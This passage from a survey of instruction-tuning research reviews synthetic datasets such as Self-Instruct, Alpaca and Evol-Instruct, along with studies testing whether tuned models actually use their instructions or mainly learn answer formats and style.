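Wang and colleagues suggest that faulty records still help because most have the right format or are partly correct. They also think that a large base model has already learned a lot about instructions in pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to bring this out. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) offers some support. It treats a response as a mixture of knowledge from pretraining and instruction-following behaviour learned later, and reports that suppressing the pretraining knowledge while generating responses produces better training data.

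In some experiments, the correctness of the training data hardly mattered. In *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B wrote answers to train a smaller model on Spider, a dataset of database questions. Training on only the correct answers was not significantly better than training on the same number of unchecked ones. However, only about 10% of the unchecked answers were wrong, compared with around 40% in Self-Instruct.

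Other studies find clear harm. *Under the Surface* (2024) used GPT-4 to turn correct outputs in Super-NaturalInstructions into wrong ones, and a model trained on the corrupted data did worse than one trained on the originals. Models trained on two human-made datasets also did better than models trained on the same amount of Self-Instruct data, and in a sample of 50 test outputs, the models trained on synthetic data made up facts much more often. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) controlled the share of false answers in the training data and found that models trained on them gave false answers even to questions they could answer correctly.

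These findings are consistent if the effect of an error depends on its source. GPT-3's own mistakes are often outputs that were already probable for the model, so training on them changes little. A deliberately false answer contradicts what the model has learned, and the easiest way to fit many such records is to start giving false answers in general. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. GPT-3's own mistakes still did some harm, since Self-Instruct gained 10 points from better outputs.

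Another way around the problem is to use human-written text as the outputs and have the model write only the instructions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took passages from the web, had a model generate an instruction that each passage could answer, and kept the pairs that the model rated highest. Because each passage was written before its instruction, it may not meet every requirement in the instruction, as with P3's prompts for news highlights.

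### Rare requests, smaller models and bias

Wang and colleagues name three limits of their method. One is that they expect it to help mostly with requests that are common in the pretraining text, and the tuned model to be brittle with unusual ones. A model can't easily write good training data for something it rarely read about. In a newer version of the method, *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) have a model analyse two seed requests and write a plan before it writes a new one. They then train Llama 3.1 8B to favour the better of two responses to each generated request. On two tests graded by other models, the trained model averaged 53.9 with these requests, 47.4 with requests written without a plan, and 46.8 with requests from real users. It is hard to tell from these averages how well the model handles unusual requests.

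They also suspected that the method works best with very large models. Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble-Instruct*, tested this by running Self-Instruct with Falcon-40B, an open base model less than a quarter of GPT-3's size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 25.6 on the 119 research tasks when tuned on Falcon's data, compared with 34.4 when tuned on GPT-3's. Much of the gap came from the prompts. When Falcon wrote tasks that need an input separately from tasks that don't, with simpler prompts for each, the score rose to 34.4 with well under half as many examples as GPT-3 had supplied. Lee and colleagues then had two tuned models answer the tasks as well and kept an answer only when the outputs overlapped, which raised the score to 37.1. But both of those models had trained on collections that include Super-NaturalInstructions data, so this last gain may come partly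 from their earlier training on similar tasks.

The third limit is that repeated rounds of generation could amplify stereotypes and other social biases, which Wang and colleagues raise as a concern rather than an observed result. Their algorithm partly guards against this because six of the eight instructions in every prompt are written by people, even in later rounds. Some later methods have dropped this safeguard. In one method described in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), the model invents the requests, responds to them and chooses the better responses, with no human-written prompts or preference labels.

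## 2021 to 2026: Tests of whether tuned models use the instruction

A model can score well on an unseen task without using the instruction. It may recognize the task from the input, copy the pattern of an example, or learn which answers are allowed and guess. Researchers have tested for this by changing the instruction while keeping the input the same. If the new instruction requires a different output but the output doesn't change, the model isn't following the instruction.

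### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that", while others were misleading, irrelevant or empty. A person who understood the instructions would do much better with the proper ones.

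The table shows how T0 did on RTE, the dataset with the record about weapons in Iraq, without training on it. "Worse" means significantly worse than with proper instructions.

| Kind of template | Example of text between premise and hypothesis | T0, 3B | T0, 11B | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as | No clear difference | No clear difference | Worse |
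| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | No clear difference | Worse | Worse |
| Irrelevant | A remark about overboiling fish flakes | No clear difference | Worse | Worse |
| Empty | (None) | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The larger T0 was more sensitive to the instruction than the smaller one, and T0++, trained on the most datasets, was the most sensitive. But even T0++ scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" in its template, the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed this template would always answer yes and score 52.7%.

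Webson and Pavlick also trained models on 4 to 256 RTE examples in each kind of template. The models learned as quickly with an irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. The answer words mattered much more. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped, so that "no" meant that the hypothesis followed. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

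Webson and Pavlick point out that if the models had not used the prompt, every template would have worked equally well. Empty templates usually did far worse than the rest, and most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading template. Perhaps almost any sentence between the premise and the hypothesis helped the model treat them as a pair to compare, whatever task it described.

### People given the same prompts

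This argument assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving the prompts to crowdworkers, who answered yes or no. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose only sentence pairs on which the instruction and the inference task had opposite correct answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the second says that a female rabbit is a buck. If the prompt asks whether the sentences share many words, the correct answer is yes, but someone judging whether the first implies the second would answer no.

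People did the inference task by default. When the prompt was an irrelevant complaint about inflections in Middle English, 79% gave the right inference answer, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. A high score with an irrelevant prompt is therefore no evidence that a model handles instructions differently from a person.

People and models did respond differently to the misleading prompts. When a prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while T0++ and GPT-4 always answered whether the first sentence implied the second. Over all ten misleading prompts, GPT-4 came closer to people than the other models did, but its results varied widely, and each prompt was tested on only five sentence pairs.

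T0++'s failure is odd because its instruction data included paraphrase identification but no inference, so its preference for inference can't have come from tuning on that task. The sentence pairs themselves may have suggested inference, as they apparently did to people who had no useful instruction.

### Training without the definition

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during training as well. They trained versions of a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct on Super-NaturalInstructions, using 10 to 800 instances per task. One version was trained with the full task definitions. For another, they cut each classification task's definition to the list of allowed answers and deleted the definitions of tasks that call for written text. For example, one classification task gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two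 middles makes it incoherent. Its reduced definition was "Label: 1. Label: 2."

The two versions did almost equally well on unseen tasks, and both did far better than untuned T5. Kung and Peng got a similar result when they trained a 3-billion-parameter T0 on its own data. The model scored 61.93 with full prompts and 60.69 with reduced ones.

The version with full definitions scored slightly higher in ROUGE-L on classification tasks, but some of this lead was an artefact of the metric. In one task, the model must identify what a marked number refers to, and 94% of the correct answers consist of the word "REFERENCE" followed by words from the text. Neither version got any of those answers exactly right, but the version with full definitions scored 33.8 points higher on the task because it wrote "REFERENCE" in 55% of its outputs, compared with 4% for the other version. The task's full definition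 contains that word eight times.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the definitions but gave each training prompt a wrong example presented as correct. They took these from the collection's negative examples, which have the right format but the wrong answer. With up to 50 instances per task, models trained this way did almost as well as models trained with correct examples. At 200 instances, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better.

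These results are weaker evidence against instruction following than they look, because each experiment left the models another source of information. The models with reduced definitions still had two correct examples in every prompt, and may well have inferred from them whether to choose the coherent or the incoherent story. The models trained on wrong examples still had the full definitions, and were given correct examples when tested. So a model can often do without one part of the instruction but may still need the other.

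### How far guessing gets

If altered instructions worked nearly as well, something else must have produced most of the gain over untuned T5. Kung and Peng measured how often a model's output on classification tasks was one of the allowed answers. For untuned T5, 27% of outputs were allowed answers and 12.78% were correct. After training on a single instance per task, 97% were allowed answers and 43% were correct.

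They compared this with random guessing. A guesser who knows that a task has *k* allowed answers is right 1/*k* of the time on average, so over *T* tasks its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k_t}$$

On the classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, guessing scored 42.6%, almost the same as the tuned model. For comparison, guessing on two tasks with two possible answers each and one task with three would give an average score of (50 + 50 + 33)/3, or about 44%.

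Dividing accuracy by the share of outputs in the right format roughly estimates how often each model was correct when it gave an allowed answer. The result is 47% (12.78/27) for untuned T5 and 44% (43/97) for the tuned model. Tuning on one instance per task therefore taught the model to answer with a label, but apparently not to choose the correct label more often.

With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, about 9 points above guessing. By then the model was doing some of what the tasks required, but far less than the rise from 12.78% to 52% suggests.

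### Forcing an allowed answer

Format can also distort comparisons between tuned models. Kung and Peng corrected for this with constrained decoding, which limits the model to allowed answers. At each step, a program assigns zero probability to every token that could not continue an allowed answer and rescales the other probabilities.

Suppose the allowed answers are "Yes" and "No", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "The", 0.3 to "No", 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.1 to everything else. Without constraints, it might write "The hypothesis does not follow", which is correct but scores zero on exact match. With constrained decoding, the probability of "No" becomes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so the model writes "No". The T0 researchers had originally scored their model in a similar way, by comparing the probabilities of the options.

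| Model | Right format (%) | Classification, exact match | Written text, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.65 | – |
| T0 | 64.61 | 34.03 | 27.36 |
| T0, constrained | 100 | 51.31 | 27.36 |
| Tk-Instruct | 96.23 | 44.29 | 42.16 |
| Tk-Instruct, constrained | 100 | 47.12 | 42.16 |

T0's classification score rose from below chance to above Tk-Instruct's without any change to the model. In 2022, Super-NaturalInstructions had reported that its largest Tk-Instruct model beat T0 by almost 30 points. T0's improvement suggests that part of that lead came from Tk-Instruct having learned the test's answer format.

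This comparison doesn't show that T0 had better training data. The Tk-Instruct model tested had 770 million parameters and was trained on only 10 instances per task. T0 was probably about 14 times as large, since its unconstrained overall score matches the one reported in 2022 for the 11-billion-parameter version. Tk-Instruct also kept a lead of nearly 15 points on written text, where there is no list of allowed answers to enforce.

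### Evidence that models do use definitions

Full definitions helped more when Kung and Peng trained LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 59.19 on classification and 48.80 on text generation with full definitions, compared with 56.61 and 45.75 with reduced ones. The gap was also about 3 points when they started from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on instructions written by an OpenAI model. These prompts had one example instead of two, which may have made the definition more useful.

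LLaMA's classification accuracy was still about 14 points above guessing with reduced definitions, so it had learned more than the answer format. It could evidently work out much of the task from the input, the labels and the example.

Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca more directly, without training it on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they removed the definitions from its prompts, its score on written text fell from 44.40 to 34.80. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points, but it had been barely above guessing. The 9.6-point drop on written text is good evidence that a tuned model uses a definition when it has one, because Alpaca, unlike the retrained models in the other experiments, had no chance to learn to manage without definitions.

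Wrong examples at test time hurt every version of Tk-Instruct, including the one trained on wrong examples. The largest losses were on analogies, such as "soda is to can as water is to what?" The models clearly used the examples, but one bad example outweighed a correct task definition that was still in the prompt.

The models that Kung and Peng trained had at most 7 billion parameters, and unlike InstructGPT, none had gone through reinforcement learning from human ratings. Testing whether larger models use the instruction requires instructions that contradict what the model would normally do.

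### Departing from a familiar task

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, had 19 models answer multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, then asked them to change the answer, for instance by printing it in capitals or adding one to it. Accuracy fell by 36% to 53% in the six largest models and by 70% to 91% in the five smallest, compared with when they only had to name the correct option. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the instruction, because some of the changes were hard in themselves. For example, reversing the letters of an answer is difficult for a model that processes text in tokens.

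In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) made simpler changes to the instructions. They told models to choose a wrong option, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 model, with three datasets per task and three wordings of each instruction. For multiple choice and sentiment, they compared only the probabilities of the allowed answers, so a model couldn't fail because of how it formatted its answer.

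Their main measure is the failure rate among questions that the model could answer when told to do so normally:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly under both instructions}}{\text{questions answered correctly under the normal instruction}}$$

Scores range from 0% for a model that always follows the changed instruction to 100% for one that ignores it. Random guessing would score about 25% on multiple choice and 50% on sentiment. The table gives averages over the three wordings.

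| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal texts) | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
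| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest model got 70% of the reading-comprehension questions right when told to answer correctly and 69% when told to answer incorrectly. The largest model almost always followed its instructions, except on MultiArith, where it solved 97% of the problems under the normal instruction but often failed to double the result when told to.

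The arithmetic figures make the small models look better at following the instruction than they are. A model that returns neither the original answer nor its double has not followed the instruction, but this measure doesn't count that as a failure. The 2-billion-parameter model also solved only about 6% of MultiArith (11 of 180 problems), so its rate there is very weak evidence.

For mid-sized models, the wording could decide the outcome. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on financial news averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. Three rates between 0 and 100% can have that average and spread only if one is around 5% and the other two are above 60%. An experiment with a single wording could therefore have found that this model nearly always obeyed or that it usually didn't.

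Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one model family and turned off the models' option to reason before answering. Both choices make the effect of model size easier to isolate, but the failure rates may not apply to the same models with reasoning turned on.

### Larger models from 2025 and 2026

*Inverse IFEval* tests larger models, with and without reasoning. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed habits they had seen in training data, then wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require the opposite. In one type, the model must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. In another, it must give ten pieces of advice without using lists or separate paragraphs. Language models judged the responses, and in a check they agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

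Here are some of the English scores:

| Model | Reasons first | Deliberate wrong answers | Unusual formatting | Code without comments | All eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | Yes | 78.9 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Yes | 75.3 | 72.7 | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 86.0 | 56.6 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Yes | 90.3 | 47.5 | 80.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Yes | 58.4 | 57.9 | 79.7 | 54.2 |
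| GPT-4.1 | No | 30.8 | 44.8 | 82.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No | 21.9 | 21.7 | 85.4 | 40.3 |

Size alone is not enough, since Qwen3-235B Instruct has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest model in Farajidizaji and Raina's study. The two tests differ in difficulty, though, because getting exactly five of ten questions wrong requires the model to keep count as well as choose wrong options. Reasoning may help partly because the model can plan which questions to miss. But reasoning isn't always enough, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also reasons before answering and scored only 32.6 on deliberate wrong answers.

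Reasoning lowered scores on one type of question, in which every option is wrong and the model should point that out. One example asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options are only 1,516 to 1,519. Qwen3-235B scored 34.8 on this type without reasoning and 5.9 with it. No instruction tells the model to reject the options, so these questions test whether it notices and reports a mistake, not whether it follows instructions. The overall scores combine both abilities.

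Ordinary tests can miss these failures. In the 2025 preprint of *Inverse IFEval*, Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can check, and 15th on the new test. The researchers blame supervised fine-tuning, because the annotators who write its training responses nearly always make them correct and tidy. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training models on different data. They compared finished models that differed in many ways.

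Newer models do somewhat better. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports Inverse IFEval scores of 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8, 78.9 for GPT-5, 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores are 3 to 4 points above their English and Chinese averages in the original study, so some of the apparent progress comes from differences in testing. In ByteDance Seed's later comparison for its Seed2.0 models, nine models scored between 69.3 and 80.9. ByteDance helped create the test, and its own models are among the highest scorers.

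### Which criticism holds up

The criticism that early benchmark gains came largely from learning the output format is well supported for classification, where one instance per task produced most of the improvement and the tuned model still did no better than guessing. Format learning explains less of LLaMA-7B's performance, and it can't explain why Alpaca's written answers got so much worse without task definitions.

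The smallest Qwen3.5 models tend to ignore an instruction that contradicts a familiar task, but the 27-billion-parameter version usually obeys the same instruction, so it is wrong to say that tuned models in general ignore instructions. According to Farajidizaji and Raina, the five models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. If so, a lack of suitable instruction data can't be the whole reason the small ones fail, and giving them more of the same data may not help much.

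## 2023: Data written by stronger chatbots, and the datasets compared side by side

GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data gained 10 points when a stronger model rewrote the outputs in that data. In 2023, this kind of distillation became a common way to make instruction data. OpenAI's models wrote the outputs, and most of the models trained on them were versions of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just released for non-commercial use.

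### Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 already tuned to follow instructions, to write 52,000 instructions with responses. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data. Writing the data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

The team started from Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks but simplified the method. According to Stanford's notes accompanying the code, the prompt specified what the new instructions should be like, whereas Self-Instruct had relied on GPT-3 to continue a list. Each query produced 20 instructions, up from at most seven in Self-Instruct, and each instruction got only one instance. The team also dropped the separate procedure for classification tasks, but the notes include no test of whether text-davinci-003 needed it.

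Five of the students who built Alpaca compared it with text-davinci-003 on the Self-Instruct team's user-oriented instructions, without knowing which model had written which response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. That is impressive for a model that cost $600 to build, but the test was small and its instructions resemble the seed tasks. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

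### Conversations from users, employees and volunteers

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a model trained on real users' conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS, a team from several universities, collected about 70,000 of these from ShareGPT, a website where people posted them. The team removed some poor or inappropriate conversations, split long ones into segments and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT's responses for about $300. This is also distillation, since ChatGPT wrote the responses, but people chose the topics and could ask follow-up questions. LMSYS did not release the data, so later studies used reproductions of it.

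OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason to have people write the responses instead. Databricks, a data and AI company, invited its employees to write instructions with responses and told them not to use generative AI. Thousands of them produced a dataset called Dolly, with more than 15,000 records, about as many as InstructGPT's first training step used. VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use* describes the model that Databricks tuned on it.

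*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger effort, in which more than 13,500 volunteers produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages, in 35 languages. A website split the work into small tasks, such as writing an opening request, replying as the user or the assistant, checking a message for spam, and ranking several replies to the same message. A message could receive several replies, and each reply could lead to more, so the data form branching trees, about 11,000 of them complete. Volunteers earned points for useful contributions. Most messages are in English or Spanish, and a few very active people wrote a large share.

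### Evol-Instruct: making instructions harder

In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that people write few difficult instructions, partly because writing them is tiring. Their method, Evol-Instruct, uses ChatGPT to make existing instructions harder.

Evol-Instruct starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for every instruction. Five ask for a harder version that adds a constraint, asks for more depth, replaces general terms with specific ones, requires more reasoning steps, or includes input such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new and rarer instruction in the same field. A harder version can add only 10 to 20 words, because Xu and colleagues thought that too many extremely difficult instructions would make the tuned model generalize less well.

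Here is an invented example of how three rounds might change one instruction:

| Round | Type of change | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Suggest a recipe for dinner. |
| 1 | Add a constraint | Suggest a recipe for dinner that takes under 30 minutes and uses only one pan. |
| 2 | Make it specific | Suggest a recipe for a lentil curry for six people, two of whom dislike spicy food, that takes under 30 minutes and uses only one pan. |
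| 3 | Require more reasoning | The same request, followed by: Then work out the cost per person if lentils cost £2 a kilo and everything else costs £5. |

ChatGPT then responds to each new instruction. The program rejects a rewrite if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, or if it contains leftover phrases such as "rewritten prompt". It also rejects a rewrite when the response is short and contains "sorry", or consists only of punctuation and very common words. The original then stays in the pool for the next round. Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions.

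None of these rules checks whether the response meets the added requirements. If ChatGPT answered the final version above with a recipe that takes an hour, the record would stay in the training data. The rules can also let through questions that make no sense. One of the paper's examples is a question about how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound can't travel.

Even so, the harder instructions helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 examples from this pool to make WizardLM. They compared it with models trained on 70,000 examples of other kinds, including an extended version of Alpaca's data with responses by ChatGPT. The last column shows the AlpacaEval score, which is the percentage of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to that of text-davinci-003.

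| Training data | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.90 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 13.67 |
| Alpaca-style | 46.63 | 8.35 | 9.2 | 33.25 |
| Shared conversations (Vicuna) | 50.84 | 24.34 | 12.5 | 70.43 |
| Evol-Instruct | 52.92 | 37.15 | 24.0 | 75.31 |

The comparison between the Alpaca-style data and Evol-Instruct is the most useful because both have the same base model, number of examples and writer of the responses. The gain must therefore come mainly from the instructions. It is less clear that their difficulty is the cause, since harder instructions usually get longer responses with more reasoning, and the study did not separate these effects.

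Subject matter also affected the scores. When Xu and colleagues started from shared conversations instead of Alpaca's instructions, the AlpacaEval score rose to 86.32 but the mathematics score fell to 31.46. They had ChatGPT sort samples of both sources and found that 11.8% of Alpaca's instructions involved mathematics, compared with 4.3% of those from the shared conversations.

### One base model, twelve datasets

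*How Far Can Camels Go?* compares many more datasets under equal conditions. The team, some of whom had worked on Self-Instruct, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of 12 datasets. They put all the data into the same chat format and used at most 100,000 examples from each research collection. The table leaves out one of the 12, Baize, and adds two mixtures of datasets.

| Training data | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics | BIG-bench Hard | Questions in 11 languages | Programming | AlpacaEval |
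|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Step-by-step answers by people | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
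| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of human-written data | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
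| Mixture of human and chatbot data | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No dataset was best at everything. Training on step-by-step answers nearly tripled the mathematics score but did little for exam questions. Flan 2022 led on exam questions and came last on AlpacaEval. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming tasks, beat Alpaca at programming with less than half as many examples written by the same model. The paper presents it as an example of how effective targeted data are, but GPT4-Alpaca, which is not specifically about programming, scored even higher on programming.

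Super-NaturalInstructions had the most uneven effect. It raised scores on exam questions and on questions in other languages by about 7 points each, but lowered the BIG-bench Hard score from 39.3 to 4.5. The prompts for that test and for mathematics included worked reasoning, and the researchers suggest that models lost the ability to reason step by step because most of the datasets contain almost no reasoning. A model trained on short answers may also have skipped the reasoning the prompt called for. Flan 2022 has many of the same tasks along with some step-by-step answers, and the model trained on it did not lose points on BIG-bench Hard.

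The researchers similarly attribute the losses on questions in other languages to a lack of multilingual data, but answer length may be a better explanation. The model trained on OpenAssistant lost 10 points even though that dataset covers 35 languages. The score depends on word overlap with a short reference answer, so chatty responses score lower. Training on any of the three datasets with the longest responses, ShareGPT, OpenAssistant and GPT4-Alpaca, reduced the score by about 10 points or more.

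Training LLaMA on Self-Instruct lowered its scores on all five benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of the dataset's outputs. The same data had helped GPT-3, but LLaMA is a different model, and three of the five benchmarks included examples in the prompt.

The base model mattered at least as much as the data. The researchers trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human and chatbot data. Average scores over the six tests rose with the amount of pretraining text, from 22.2 for OPT to 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2. Tuning also helped larger models less. The mixture raised the exam score of the smallest LLaMA by 13.3 points but that of the 65-billion-parameter version by only 0.5.

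### When judges and benchmarks disagree

GPT-4 usually rated models higher when they wrote more. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was rewarding length itself, since responses with more content can be better. But GPT-4's ranking reveals little about mathematics or knowledge. A small model trained on ShareGPT conversations won 70.5% of the time, while a model five times its size, trained on the mixture of human and chatbot data, won 61.8%. Yet the larger model scored 59.0 in mathematics and the small one 27.0.

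Human raters and GPT-4 also disagreed at times. GPT-4 preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full mixture to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, by win rates of 48.6% to 43.4%. When the raters judged each response separately, they found more of the larger model's responses acceptable. The larger model probably wrote plainer answers with fewer serious mistakes.

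An earlier version of the Evol-Instruct paper, *WizardLM* (2023), reports that human annotators and GPT-4 disagreed in the other direction. On the most difficult instructions, ten annotators preferred the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM to ChatGPT, by 42.9% to 35.0%, but GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT. The paper suggests that people liked WizardLM's tidy and vivid formatting and gave extra credit for code that ran. The 2023 abstract presents the human result as a success, but the 2024 version's abstract leaves it out.

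Scores given by a judge are also easy to misread. GPT-4 gave marks out of ten to chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS announced on this basis that Vicuna had over 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though it called the test "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote. By the same calculation, untuned LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality, although it often fails to follow instructions at all.

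### The imitation study

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, asked what a model gains from training on ChatGPT's outputs. They collected conversations from ShareGPT, ChatGPT's answers from a research dataset, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' and ChatGPT's responses to 255 new requests, without knowing which was which.

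The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data did not improve these ratings much, but a larger base model did. On exam questions and tests of programming and factual knowledge, the models did no better than untuned LLaMA, and sometimes worse.

The models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT contained a list in 83% of these cases. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's outputs and 98% of the tuned model's. When Gudibande and colleagues asked their model to compare two reinforcement learning methods, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. A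 crowdworker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed this. The test also left out programming requests, because crowdworkers couldn't check them reliably.

Refusals are part of this style. *How Far Can Camels Go?* measured how often models wrote hateful text when prompted to. The rate was 82.6% for the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 2.5% after training on ShareGPT conversations and 1.2% after training on GPT4-Alpaca. ChatGPT's rate was 27.7%. The researchers think the tuned models had learned to refuse too strongly, without ChatGPT's balance between refusing and helping.

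### Which skills distillation can transfer

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked much better when aimed at a single task. They took ten factual questions with answers from the Natural Questions dataset and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. The table shows accuracy on the dataset's real questions.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7B | LLaMA, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's outputs | 10 | 15 |
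| 6,000 similar questions with answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. The 6,000 examples probably didn't supply many of the facts in the test. They did show the model how to answer, because the prompt had asked ChatGPT for answers of just a few words, which also score well on the test. Format may therefore explain part of both the gain from the narrow data and the loss from the broad data. Gudibande and colleagues make the related argument that fine-tuning in general mostly helps a model bring out knowledge it already has from pretraining.

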